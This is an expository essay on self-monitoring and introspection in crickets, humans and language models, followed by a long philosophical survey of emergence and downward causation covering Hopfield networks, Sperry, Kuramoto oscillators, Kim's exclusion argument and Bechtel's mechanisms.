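# Emergent self-reflective properties in networks of neurons and in artificial neural networks

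## Self-monitoring, networks and emergence

A system monitors itself when it uses a signal about its own states or actions to guide what it does next. Humans and insects do this, and researchers now debate whether the large artificial neural networks that generate text can too.

People can tell at once when they have pressed the wrong key under time pressure. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) traces the study of this ability to Patrick Rabbitt's experiments of the 1960s, in which people very reliably detected and corrected their own errors without being told about them.

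A male field cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together. According to *A History of Corollary Discharge*, the song exceeds 100 decibels at the source, and the cricket's ears are on its front legs. Yet a singing cricket still responds to outside sounds. The circuit that drives the wings also sends a copy of its command, called a corollary discharge, to the auditory pathway, which damps the pathway's response during the song. *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge* (Poulet and Hedwig, 2006) traced this damping to a single neuron.

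The last case is Claude Opus 4.1, a language model made by Anthropic. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic employee, injected a pattern of activity into the model and asked whether it noticed anything. In a minority of trials, the model answered that it detected an injected thought and correctly identified it.

In each case, a signal about the system's own workings seems to affect what the system does, but it is much less clear that the three systems have the same kind of ability.

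### Self-monitoring, metacognition and introspection

The cricket has a simple form of self-monitoring, in which a signal about its own action changes how it processes the next sound, without any judgement. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) has a stricter requirement, that a representation of the system's own earlier state evaluate a public consequence of that state and then guide behaviour. Damping a noise probably does not count as evaluating it. The same paper cites a distinction the psychologists Nelson and Narens made between monitoring, in which a higher level represents a lower-level process, and control, in which the higher level influences what happens next. A student who knows she has not learned a chapter but still does not study it is monitoring without control.

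Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking, such as judging how likely an answer is to be right. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, define it first by behaviour. An observer decides whether a faint light appeared, which is a first-order response, and then rates her confidence in that decision, which is a second-order response because it depends on the first. They warn that a second-order response need not come from a second-order representation, which matters for almost every experiment in this field. The observer's confidence might track only the brightness of the light, with nothing in her head that represents the decision as a decision.

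First-order computation is processing about the task, while second-order computation represents the system's own processing of the task. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, explain this distinction by comparison with programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

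Introspection, a narrower concept still, is a report on one's own internal state that is caused by that state and not merely inferred from the input or from one's outward behaviour. Someone who learns that she is angry from seeing her face in the mirror has not introspected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three minimum conditions: the process must concern the mind, only one's own mind, and what is happening in it now or a moment ago. Many philosophers also require a special effort of reflection, which rules out the constant, unnoticed monitoring of one brain system by another.

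Lindsey sets four criteria for a language model's description of its own state. The description must be accurate. It must also depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that describes itself as a transformer because its training data contained that sentence fails this criterion, although the sentence is true. The state must influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already produced. Finally, the model must register the fact about its state before or while reporting it, rather than the state simply causing the model to output a word. Lindsey concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this last criterion.

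*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as introspecting only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The underlying requirement is privileged access, meaning information about a system's state that an observer who sees only its inputs and outputs does not have.

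None of these abilities settles whether there is conscious experience. People can monitor themselves without being aware of what they are responding to. *Working Memory and Consciousness* cites an experiment by Charles and colleagues in which participants detected their own errors above chance even under subliminal conditions. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* cites a patient who had no visual experience in part of the visual field but bet as much money on answers about that part as on answers about the intact part. A person can also consciously see and classify an object without making any second-order judgement.

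Some psychologists reserve the word "introspection" for reports on conscious states, but by that definition one would have to know whether a machine is conscious before calling its report introspective. Lindsey says his results might count as evidence of access consciousness (the availability of information for reasoning and report) but do not bear directly on phenomenal consciousness (felt experience). How relevant they are to experience depends on the theory one starts from. In higher-order theories, consciousness requires representing one's own states, while in theories that tie experience to biology, such representation may be irrelevant.

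### Neurons, units and transformers

A neuron is a cell that receives current through synapses, the junctions where other neurons contact it. When the voltage across its membrane stays well above the resting level, the neuron fires a train of brief pulses. The firing rate rises with the voltage and then levels off.

An artificial unit reproduces little of this beyond the arithmetic. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. A layer is a set of units that process the same input in parallel, and their activations, listed in order, form an activation vector. This vector can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per unit, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable concepts. For example, Lindsey recorded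 a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control prompt, and used the difference as a vector for "all caps".

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions in the text into every position, and a block of ordinary units then processes the result. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

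Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. But attention at a later position can read vectors the model computed at earlier positions, so a model halfway through an answer can use traces of its earlier processing as well as the words it has produced. Introspection that meets Lindsey's third criterion requires some route of this kind.

Training sets a model's weights in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample dialogues and reinforcing the answers they prefer. Both stages complicate any test of introspection. The text used in the first stage contains many people's descriptions of their own minds, so a model can learn to produce such descriptions whether or not they correspond to anything inside it. Post-training affects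 how readily a model describes itself. Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended to refuse introspective exercises, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better.

### Emergent properties

An emergent property is a property of a whole that none of its parts has alone. Emergence in this sense is very common. Shalizi, in his notebook *Emergent Properties*, gives the example of a gas's pressure. No molecule has a pressure, yet the molecules entirely explain the pressure, and physicists can calculate it in advance. Shalizi calls himself a reductionist and does not object to this kind of emergence.

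A weakly emergent property follows from a system's parts and their interactions, though it may be hard to derive without simulation. A strongly emergent property cannot be derived from the parts even in principle, and it has causal powers of its own.

C. D. Broad gave the classic criterion for strong emergence in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. The characteristic properties of a whole made of A, B and C in an arrangement R are emergent if they "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes with a different arrangement. This test is severe because the properties must remain impossible to deduce even for someone who has studied the parts interacting in every other combination. Broad held that the parts and their arrangement completely determine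 emergent properties, but by a law that nobody could derive from more general ones.

Shalizi objects that no one could establish emergence of this kind, because at best one can say that nobody has managed the deduction so far. The objection has some force, since Broad used a test of what people could know to identify a difference he believed existed in the world. It shows that failing to explain a property is poor evidence that the property is strongly emergent, but not that strongly emergent properties do not exist.

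Higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones if the higher cannot differ unless the lower do. If a person's confidence supervenes on her brain, for example, she cannot become more confident unless something in her brain changes. Shalizi argues that this amounts to saying that the higher level is a mathematical function of the lower, which is all that a reductionist wants. Believers in strong emergence usually accept supervenience too, but they disagree with believers in weak emergence about the kind of necessity that links the levels. On the weak view the link is absolutely necessary, so fixing the parts fixes the whole, whereas on the strong view it holds only because the laws of nature include an extra law that connects the two.

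Whole-part causation, the best-known kind of downward causation, is the causal influence of a whole on its own parts. Strong emergentists typically believe in it, since the new powers they ascribe to wholes act on the parts as well as on later states of the whole. This conflicts with the causal closure of the physical, roughly the thesis that every basic physical effect has a purely physical cause at that level. Weak emergentists accept closure but say that a whole can still make a distinctive difference without having any power that its parts lack.

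### A memory that no unit has

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), the physicist John Hopfield asked whether useful computation might arise spontaneously among many simple neurons, much as stable magnetic domains arise among the atoms of a magnet. His example, small enough to check by hand, was a memory that returns a complete item when given a fragment of it, such as a full reference when given one author's name and the year.

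Each unit in the network has two possible states, which in one version of the model are 1 and −1. Connections run in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. At random moments, each unit independently adds up its weighted inputs and takes the value 1 if the sum is above zero and −1 if it is below. To store a pattern, one sets the weight between every two units to the product of their values in the pattern. For several patterns, one adds up the products.

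Take four units and the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). Units 1 and 2 have equal values, so the weight between them is 1. So is the weight between units 3 and 4. The other four weights join units with opposite values, and each is −1. Now start the network from a damaged copy, (−1, 1, −1, −1), in which the first unit is wrong. The input to the first unit is

(1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 3.

The sum is positive, so the unit flips back to 1, which restores the pattern. The order of updating makes no difference here, because in the damaged state the inputs to units 2, 3 and 4 are 1, −1 and −1, which match their current values. After the repair the four inputs are 3, 3, −3 and −3, so no unit changes again.

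Hopfield showed why such a network settles. He defined a quantity E, analogous to energy, as the negative of a sum over all pairs of units, in which each pair contributes the weight between the two units times their two values. When the weights are the same in both directions, no update can raise E. In the example, E falls from 0 to −6 when the first unit flips. Stored patterns lie at the bottom of valleys in E, and a damaged pattern starts partway up a slope.

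Larger networks behave similarly, with some failures. Hopfield stored five random patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states. About 85% of trials ended in a stored memory and about 10% in stable states of no obvious meaning. Capacity is roughly 0.15 patterns per unit. With 15 patterns in 100 units, the network recalled about half with fewer than five errors and ended far from the rest.

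The network as a whole recalls the pattern through steps that are each a local sum. No unit holds the pattern or any information about whether the network is near it. This is not strong emergence by Broad's test, because anyone who has learned the summing rule from another network and has the six weights can deduce the recall by hand. It is still natural to say that the memory pulled the first unit back into place, though one can equally say that three numbers added up to 3. Both describe the same event, and the philosophical dispute about whole-part causation is over whether the first description identifies a cause that the second leaves out.

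The four-unit network recalls patterns but does not monitor itself, because nothing in it registers whether it has recalled well or badly. Hopfield came closer to self-monitoring when he overloaded 100 units with 500 patterns, too many for any to be stable. Unfamiliar starting states still usually set off a faster initial rate of flipping than familiar ones. This signal is spread across the network, and Hopfield observed that only an additional class of neurons or devices, one that averages over the whole group, could read it.

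### What divides the views

The minimum size of a self-monitoring network depends on how the ability arises. If it comes from interaction on a large scale, small circuits should lack it. If it requires a second-order part that reads the state of a first-order one, as Hopfield's familiarity signal does, that part might be quite small. Crickets do something similar with a single neuron, which damps their response to their own song. How much this example shows about how small a self-monitoring network can be depends on whether such damping is the same kind of ability as doubting one's own answer.

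Anyone who thinks that a brain as a whole causes anything must say what its overall state adds to the synapses, voltages and pulses through which each neuron receives its input. Those who disagree still have to explain why descriptions of the whole so often predict and explain what is unclear from a list of local events.

Correct reports about internal states are not enough to show that a machine represents those states as its own. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector passes a threshold. The rule could detect interventions reliably, through a direct causal path, without any such representation. An experimenter with full access to a transformer can record every activation, change any of them and rerun the same forward pass, which nobody can do with a brain. The experimenter can then trace each step to the numbers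 that produced it, but still needs a criterion for what pattern of results would count as the whole network acting on its parts.

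## The view that the whole brain acts on its neurons

Roger Sperry, a neuroscientist who shared the 1981 Nobel Prize in Medicine for his work on split-brain patients, gave the best-known modern defence of whole-part causation in the brain. He estimated that when he began, 99.9% of brain researchers thought they could safely ignore conscious mental forces. Sperry recalls in *Mind-Brain Interaction* (1980) that even John Eccles, a physiologist who believed in a separate, non-physical mind, told a conference in 1964 that neurophysiologists "simply have no use for consciousness" in explaining the nervous system.

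Sperry had reached the opposite conclusion that spring. While preparing a lecture on brain evolution, he was working with the general idea that in nested systems, the larger unit controls the smaller ones inside it. This implied that mental states control electrical events in the brain, which he found awkward at first.

### Sperry's chain of command

In *The Chicago lectures; Roger W. Sperry, part 1*, a 1965 radio talk, Sperry argued that consciousness is a property of the pattern of activity in a living brain. He expected many of his colleagues to accept this. His second claim, which was controversial, was that such properties have causal power in the brain, as emergent properties do everywhere else in nature. He summed up the issue as "who pushes whom around in the population of causal forces that occupy the cranium".

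Sperry supported the second step by describing successive levels of matter. Subatomic particles interact with great energy but stay trapped inside atoms. Atoms belong to molecules and go where the molecule goes. At the top are the large patterns of excitation that correspond to mental states. Closer to Truth's *Sperry’s Mentalist Paradigm* quotes the printed version of the lecture, which includes neurons in the series. Brain cells have little control over when they fire, Sperry writes, because the "firing orders for the day come from a higher command". He meant that the properties of the whole circuit system largely govern the flow and timing of impulses through any one cell.

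In Sperry's example, a patient groans while feeling pain in a left hand that surgeons amputated months earlier. Sperry held that the pain itself causes the groan, rather than the physiology of nerve impulses as such. Impulses also occur in pleasure and every other sensation, so the pattern they form sets this case apart.

This shows less than Sperry wanted. People who explain the brain by its parts also think that the arrangement of impulses matters, since the same impulses along other routes would reach other muscles. They dispute that the pattern does anything beyond what the arranged impulses do, and the phantom hand example is consistent with both views. Sperry conceded that the facts could not settle the matter, because nobody knew how the brain encodes a sensation. He thought that both he and the materialists were going beyond the evidence, but that his position was stronger and more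 appealing.

Sperry held that the usual laws of physics and electrochemistry still apply at every cell, fibre and synapse, and that the higher levels depend on these processes working normally. Higher forces have "superseded" the lower ones, as he put it, without cancelling them. Here he differed from Eccles, who in the 1950s had written of "ghostly influences" on synapses. By 1980 the two men agreed that the mind controls neural events, but Sperry insisted that no mind exists apart from a working brain.

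### Control in both directions

In a 1969 paper, Sperry compared the brain to an eddy, which carries drops of water around, and to a wheel rolling downhill, which carries its own molecules. A molecule in the rim follows a looping path that it would never take alone. The size of the wheel and the slope of the hill explain this path. The molecule still keeps its usual bonds with its neighbours.

On this account, the parts also control the whole. The wheel rolls only because its molecules hold together, and a conscious state exists only because neurons fire in a certain way. In *Mind-Brain Interaction*, Sperry describes the determination between levels as reciprocal. His opponents agree that neurons determine mental states. He was defending the further claim that mental states act on neurons when he wrote, in *Mental Phenomena as Causal Determinants in Brain Functions* (1975), that mental events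 are "causes rather than correlates".

The philosopher William Hasker found the example of the wheel unhelpful for two reasons. First, rolling leaves the wheel's molecules in the same positions relative to each other, whereas a conscious state that makes a difference has to change how neurons interact. Second, ordinary mechanics explains the rolling entirely from the parts and the forces on them. Both objections are fair. The first does not apply to the eddy, because drops of water change places inside it, but the second does.

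An earlier critic, the psychologist Dalbir Bindra, expressed "puzzlement" in the title of a 1970 article, and Sperry later listed him among the readers who had mistaken the theory for dualism. The mistake is understandable. Saying that a pain directs nerve impulses seems to add nothing if the pain is just a pattern of those impulses, but if it is something more, there seem to be two things in the skull, with one acting on the other.

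Sperry replied to Bindra the same year. His usual answer to the charge of dualism, which Closer to Truth quotes, is that conscious properties and the brain process are inseparable but different, as any emergent property differs from the structure underneath it. This answers the charge but does not explain how a property can act on the structure that has it. The liquidity of water is also inseparable from the molecules and different from them, but few people would say that it acts on them.

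In 1980 Sperry reported that no one had found a logical flaw in his theory, though he admitted that its concepts could not be tested directly by experiment. He was encouraged that psychologists had gone back to explaining behaviour by images, ideas and feelings, and he was still making this case a year before his death (Sperry, 1993). But the return to mental explanations is weak evidence for whole-part causation, because a psychologist can explain an action by a belief without holding that the belief acts downward on neurons.

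### Termite jaws and convection cells

The social scientist Donald Campbell coined the term "downward causation" in 1974 and argued for it from natural selection. His example was the jaw of a worker termite, which conforms to the law of levers because its hinge and muscle attachments are placed where they give a powerful bite. Chemistry explains how each protein in the jaw forms, but it allows countless other arrangements of those proteins. This one exists because ancestors with well-placed hinges survived and left descendants. The law of levers and the survival of whole animals therefore help determine where molecules are.

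For soldier termites, the explanation must also include the colony. Soldiers cannot feed themselves because their jaws are so specialised for fighting, so they can exist only in a colony whose workers feed them. The distribution of protein in a soldier's jaw therefore depends partly on how termites divide their labour.

Campbell's argument is probably the hardest of these to deny, partly because it claims less than Sperry's. Selection acts over many generations, and Campbell said that he was treating a long run of births and deaths as one cause. A living termite's jaw does not rearrange its own proteins. Sperry's argument requires a pattern of excitation that directs impulses as they occur. Learning falls between the two. If an animal keeps the synaptic changes that led to a successful action, the success of the whole animal has selected among its connections, although this too takes time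 and works through ordinary signals.

Arthur Peacocke, a biochemist and Anglican priest, looked for cases in which a whole affects its parts here and now. His best-known example is a thin layer of liquid over a hot plate. While the plate is only slightly warmer than the liquid's surface, heat passes upward from molecule to molecule and the liquid stays still. Above a critical temperature difference, the liquid circulates in a regular pattern of cells, often hexagonal, and huge numbers of molecules move together across distances millions of times their own size.

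Peacocke at first called this top-down causation but later preferred "whole-part influence", which does not suggest a push. (He wanted a model of how God could affect the world without breaking its laws.) The later term suits the example of a convection cell. Each molecule in the cell still moves because its neighbours strike it and gravity pulls on it. But whether cells form, and how wide they are, depends on the depth of the layer and the temperatures at its top and bottom, which are properties of the whole arrangement and not of any single molecule.

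### The whole as a constraint

Several later writers, including Alicia Juarrero and Terrence Deacon, make facts of this kind central to their accounts. They argue that the whole constrains its parts, limiting what they can do, much as the banks of a canal determine where water flows without driving it. The cosmologist George Ellis has perhaps the clearest version. He argues that the laws of physics apply everywhere, but that their results depend on the context. He often uses the example of a computer, in which the same transistors, under the same laws, carry different currents depending on the program loaded.

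Closer to Truth's *Ellis's Strong Emergence and Top-Down Causation* quotes Ellis as saying that lower levels are "conscripted to higher level purposes" without any physical law being broken. He concludes from this that physics is not causally complete, and that a complete set of causes must include the upward and downward interactions among all the levels.

The conclusion seems to go further than the example supports. The same page cites a distinction by the philosopher David Chalmers that shows why. Like emergence, downward causation is weak if one could in principle deduce the effect of the whole on the parts from the starting conditions and the low-level laws, and strong if not. The computer is a weak case because a full description of the machine's particles would include the loaded program, which is a pattern of physical states in the memory, and the context also consists of particles.

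Ellis also argues that randomness among molecules helps make room for agency. If molecular events leave several outcomes open, a higher level could select among them, and perhaps this happens in cells. But randomness alone does not give the whole a causal role. One would still have to show that the whole, rather than its parts, does the selecting. Chalmers says he does not know whether strong downward causation exists, but he considers quantum mechanics the most likely place for it.

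Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2024), in *Mental causation in a physical world*, raise a different objection, that Ellis's examples do not involve a whole and its parts. A program in read-only memory controls a processor without containing it, because the two are separate pieces of hardware. The motor cortex and the muscle it controls are likewise separate organs. In genuine whole-part causation, the cause and the effect must share physical material.

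Their own candidate is a network with two modules, each of which transforms numbers, and a built-in target that the order of the two transformations should make no difference. Suppose one module doubles its input and the other adds 1. Doubling 5 and then adding 1 gives 11, while adding 1 and then doubling gives 12, so the error is 1. Neither module has this error by itself, because it depends on how the two relate. A learning procedure then reduces the error by adjusting the weights inside both modules, so a property of the pair changes its parts. Nobody has to supply a correct answer from outside to calculate this error.

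The scheme meets their condition about shared material. Still, one can calculate the error from the two modules' weights, and something has to calculate it. In their demonstration, ordinary training software does this. They also don't explain how a brain would come to have such a target.

### Haken's order parameters

From the 1970s, the physicist Hermann Haken developed synergetics, a mathematical theory of self-organising systems. His main example was the laser. At low power, the atoms emit light out of step with each other. Above a threshold, one light wave grows and suppresses the others, and the atoms emit in step with it. Haken called the strength of such a wave an order parameter, and he called the dependence of the other variables on it the slaving principle.

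The principle rests on a difference in speed. Let q be the order parameter and s one of the other variables:

dq/dt = λq − qs

ds/dt = −γs + q²

Here λ is the rate at which q grows when it is small, and γ is the rate at which s dies away without q. If γ is much larger than λ, then s reaches its balance point, q²/γ, before q has changed noticeably. Substituting q²/γ for s in the first equation gives

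dq/dt = λq − q³/γ

and s has dropped out. With λ = 1 and γ = 100, a small positive q grows until it settles at 10, and s settles at 1. With a negative λ, a small q fades to zero and s fades with it. In a system with thousands of fast variables, the same step can leave a handful of slow ones from which one can work out the rest.

Haken described the relation as circular, although "slaving" sounds like command. In the equations above, s stops q from growing without limit. The mathematics also requires only that q be slow, not that it belong to a whole. The laser is a doubtful case of whole-part causation for the reason Ohmura and Kuniyoshi give against Ellis: the atoms emit the light wave but do not compose it.

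### Kuramoto's oscillators

A model that the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced in 1975 avoids this difficulty because it contains nothing except its parts. Imagine N oscillators, such as flashing fireflies or regularly firing neurons, each going round its cycle like the hand of a clock. Oscillator k has a phase θₖ, which is its position in the cycle, and a natural speed ωₖ. Each oscillator also pulls every other towards its own phase, with a strength that depends on the coupling K:

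dθₖ/dt = ωₖ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θₖ)

With a thousand oscillators, the sum has a thousand terms. To simplify it, draw each phase as an arrow of length 1 and take the average of all the arrows. The average arrow, which physicists call the mean field, has a length r and a direction ψ. If the phases are spread evenly round the cycle, the arrows cancel and r is 0. If all the oscillators are in step, r is 1. In symbols, with i as the square root of −1,

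r exp(iψ) = (1/N) Σⱼ exp(iθⱼ)

Now multiply both sides by exp(−iθₖ) and keep only the imaginary parts. The left side becomes r sin(ψ − θₖ), and the right side becomes the average of sin(θⱼ − θₖ), which is the sum in the first equation divided by N. So the first equation turns into

dθₖ/dt = ωₖ + K r sin(ψ − θₖ)

The other oscillators no longer appear one by one. They affect oscillator k only through the length and direction of the average arrow.

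Four oscillators are enough to check this. If two are at 0° and two are at 90°, the average of the sines for the first oscillator, at 0°, is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.5. The average arrow has length 0.71 and points to 45°, and 0.71 × sin 45° is also 0.5. If the other three oscillators move to about 12°, 63° and 115°, the average arrow stays the same, and so does the pull on the first oscillator.

The size of r depends on the coupling, K. Suppose there are very many oscillators and their natural speeds follow a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-shaped curve with long tails, that falls to half its height at a distance of 1 from the centre. If K is below the critical value of 2, the oscillators drift at their own speeds and r is 0. Above 2, r settles at √(1 − 2/K), which is about 0.71 when K is 4.

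To find the threshold, one assumes a value of r and requires the oscillators to produce it. An oscillator can lock to the mean field, keeping a fixed distance from it, if its natural speed differs from the centre of the distribution by less than Kr. The rest keep moving relative to the field, and their contributions to the average cancel, so the locked oscillators must produce all of r. As K rises from zero, a solution other than r = 0 first appears at K = 2/(πg(0)), where g(0) is the height of the distribution at its centre. Here g(0) is 1/π, so the threshold is 2. At K = 4, Kr is about 2.8 and about 78% of the oscillators lock.

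A collective variable can therefore summarise all the influence on a part exactly. It also shows why weak coupling produces no lasting synchrony, rather than a little, which a list of pairwise pulls would not show. Hopfield's four-unit memory can be rewritten in the same way. The input of 3 that repaired the damaged unit equals the unit's stored value times the difference between the number of other units that matched the stored pattern and the number that did not.

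The summary is this simple because every oscillator pulls equally on every other. A neuron, however, receives signals from particular cells through synapses of different strengths, so a single average may not capture what reaches it. Experiments are needed to determine how much the state of a whole brain affects single neurons.

Even in Kuramoto's model, r is computed from the phases, so nobody can raise it without moving at least one oscillator. Any experiment on r is therefore also an experiment on the parts, and the philosopher Jaegwon Kim would say that the parts already do all the causing. Someone who thinks the whole acts on its parts can point to the example of the four oscillators. Three of them moved, but the pull on the first didn't change because the average arrow stayed the same. That is some reason to cite the arrow as the cause rather than the particular phases behind it.

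## The view that organised parts do all the causal work

Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known argument that the parts of a system do all the causing. *Making Sense of Emergence* (Kim, 1999) treats Sperry as a modern emergentist and restates his claims step by step to test whether they are coherent. Kim asked what a whole could add once its parts, arranged as they are, have had their effects. He did not dispute that large things can affect small ones.

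### The vase and the eddy

A sculptor's chisel makes a block of marble beautiful. The beauty depends on the marble's shape, colour and texture, and any block with the same features would be just as beautiful, however it got them. So either the chiselling or the present shape could explain the beauty. Kim answers that the chiselling made the marble beautiful by giving it that shape. In the same way, a bee sting causes pain by causing the neural activity from which pain arises. Kim generalises that to cause any property above the bottom level, one must cause the conditions from which it arises. He calls this the principle of downward causation.

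The principle implies that any mental state that has effects must affect the brain, so mental states cannot affect only other mental states. A doubt, for example, can cause a worry only by causing the neural activity underneath the worry.

Kim sees nothing strange in downward causation as such. He gives the example of a one-kilogram vase that falls from his office window and pushes air molecules aside. No part of the vase has a mass of one kilogram, so the vase has powers that none of its parts has. But the air molecules are not parts of the vase, whereas the drops that Sperry's eddy carries round are the drops that compose it. Kim calls the eddy's kind of causation reflexive downward causation, and he considers it first without a time delay and then with one.

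The eddy swirls at noon because each drop is moving in a certain way at noon. Kim thinks the swirl cannot also cause one of those drops to move that way at noon. Under what he calls the causal-power actuality principle, a thing can use the powers that a property gives it only when it already has the property. If the drop is not yet moving that way, one of the conditions for the swirl is missing, so there is no swirl to cause the movement. If the drop is already moving that way, there is no movement left for the swirl to cause.

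Kim admits that one could reject the principle and accept causal circles. Two things can support each other at the same moment, as when two playing cards lean together and each holds the other up. But neither card contains the other, so the example doesn't show that a whole, such as the pair, can hold up one of its own parts.

The circle disappears if the whole affects its parts only after a delay. The swirl at noon affects a drop one second later, and the drop's later movement did not help produce the swirl at noon. Kim finds such cases everywhere. When he walks to the kitchen for a drink of water, for example, all his organs are there ten seconds later. He considers these cases harmless and rather unremarkable, because people expect an object's state at one time to affect its state a moment later. Kuramoto's oscillators are another such case, because his equation uses the average arrow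 at one moment to give the rate at which each oscillator will move on.

### The exclusion argument

The delayed case meets a different difficulty. Take a person who doubts her last answer and slows down on the next one. Call the doubt M, the neural activity from which it arises P, and the later neural activity that slows her hand P\*. A believer in mental causation holds that M causes P\*. Kim's argument then runs as follows:

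1. P is enough for M. Given that neural activity, the doubt must occur.
2. If M causes P\*, then M is enough for P\*, at least if a cause is something that guarantees its effect by law.
3. So P is enough for P\* as well, and qualifies as its cause.
4. P, M and P\* do not form a chain in which P causes the doubt and the doubt then causes the slowing, because the relation between a property and the base it arises from is not causation.

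Nothing is then left for M to explain. Philosophers call this the exclusion argument. Kim concludes that emergent properties, which by definition do not reduce to their bases, have no effects if they exist. Extending that conclusion to the whole mind would threaten moral responsibility because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* points out, it is hard to hold people responsible for behaviour that their deliberations and decisions did not cause.

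Kim allows that M can still be a cause if it reduces to P, and self-monitoring can probably be reduced in this way. To reduce a property, in Kim's sense, one first defines it by its causes and effects, then finds what fills that role, and finally explains how it does so. Biologists reduced the gene in this way. A gene is defined as whatever transmits characteristics from parents to offspring, and biologists found that DNA does this.

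Kim doubts that anyone can define the felt quality of pain by its causes and effects. But he thinks people can imagine building systems that process information, reason and use information to guide behaviour, and that some robots arguably do so already. Self-monitoring is an ability of this kind. Suppose the woman's doubt is defined as the state that errors tend to produce and that slows the next response. Then her doubt on this occasion is the neural activity P, and it has all of P's effects.

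On Kim's view, the property has no causal powers beyond those of whatever fills its role. Kim also argues that if very different things can fill a role, the property defined by that role groups together causes with little in common and is unfit for scientific laws. On this reasoning, no law about self-monitoring could cover both a human cortex and a computer chip. That conclusion seems too strong, because everything that fills the role has, by definition, the causes and effects that define it, and a science could study what follows from those.

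The "parts" in this argument include their arrangement. In a note at the end of the paper, Kim accepts that complex systems can have causal powers that simpler ones lack, and he attributes these powers to the organised structure. Neurons connected in a brain, for example, can do things that the same neurons could not do unconnected. The exclusion argument therefore challenges the causal power of a property that is supposed to be something more than the arranged parts, as Sperry believed consciousness was, but it doesn't show that wholes are never causes.

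### Causes that stay within a level

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, agree that wholes do not act on their own parts, but they assume that there are causes at higher levels. They count one thing as being at a lower level than another only if it is a working part of the mechanism for something the other does. A virus that kills a general is far smaller than she is, but it is not one of her working parts, so the virus causing her death is ordinary causation between things of different sizes.

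The general's heart is one of her working parts. If she has a heart attack, her tissues lose their oxygen supply and stop functioning. Her death is that loss of function, rather than a further event caused by it. Craver and Bechtel call this relation constitution.

They give several reasons for not counting constitution as causation. A cause should be distinct from its effect, but a whole overlaps its parts. Causes usually come before their effects, but the states of a whole and its parts occur at the same time. Causation also tends to run one way, as when a virus causes spots but the spots do not cause the infection. By contrast, a change in a whole is always a change in some of its parts, and vice versa. They concede that none of these reasons is decisive, since philosophers dispute most of them.

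Their tennis example looks like top-down causation. When Hal starts a match, his muscle cells begin to use more glucose, so the match seems to have changed the cells. Craver and Bechtel divide the explanation into two parts. In the first, nerve signals reach the muscles, and the muscle cells break down ATP, a molecule that stores energy, into ADP in order to contract. These events are part of Hal's playing tennis and do not result from it. In the second, the extra ADP accepts phosphate from a compound near the end of the pathway that breaks down glucose, which lets earlier reactions in the pathway go ahead and more glucose enter at the start.

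In the second half of the explanation, every cause is an event in the cells that acts on another event in the cells. The match is involved only because the first of these events are part of playing tennis. Craver and Bechtel call the change in glucose use a mechanistically mediated effect, meaning that it combines constitution between levels with causation within a single level.

Craver and Bechtel's account also explains why some experiments look like tests of causation between levels. A neuroscientist can give a volunteer a task and see which brain regions become active, or study how damage to a region impairs performance. The first procedure changes the whole and observes the parts, and the second does the reverse. Craver and Bechtel think these experiments identify the parts that constitute an ability, which would explain why the experiments work in both directions.

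But the tennis example gives the match itself little causal role. If all the causes in the explanation are events in cells, there seems to be little reason to speak of a cause at the level of the whole player. Several philosophers objected that the account, like Kim's, allows causation only at the lowest level. Bechtel (2017) largely accepted the criticism and tried to repair the account in *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics*.

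### Modules and constraints

Bechtel first needs a reason to treat one group of parts, rather than another, as a whole. He represents the parts as nodes in a network and their effects on each other as links. In many biological networks, some groups of nodes have far more links among themselves than with the rest. One measure of this is the clustering coefficient, the share of possible links among a node's neighbours that exist. If three of the six possible links among four neighbours exist, the coefficient is 0.5. Bechtel calls a highly clustered group a module and counts it as a mechanism when its parts together produce something scientists want to explain.

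His main example is the daily clock inside mammalian cells. The genes *Per* and *Cry* produce two proteins, which return to the cell's nucleus and block the genes that made them. As the proteins break down, production starts again. This feedback gives the cell a cycle of about a day. Researchers later found more than 300 other genes that affect the rhythm, but did not count them as core parts of the clock because they are much less interconnected.

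The state of the clock changes how its parts respond to light. A light signal from the eye increases the activity of *Per*. In the daytime, that activity is already at its maximum, so a pulse of light has no effect. Early in the night, when the activity is falling, light prolongs it and delays the clock. Late in the night, when the activity is rising again, light speeds up the rise and advances the clock. Predicting the effect of the same signal therefore requires knowing the phase of the whole cycle.

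Bechtel describes this as the whole constraining its parts. He also uses constraints to answer Kim. The laws of physics alone do not determine where a marble will roll, because the path also depends on the slope it is on. Scientists must discover such constraints case by case, and nobody can list all the possible ones in advance. Bechtel concludes that the physical world is not closed in the sense Kim's argument requires. *Mechanisms and Downward Causation* makes a similar proposal, which combines constitution with partial constraint, and also concludes that Kim's argument does not rule out downward causation.

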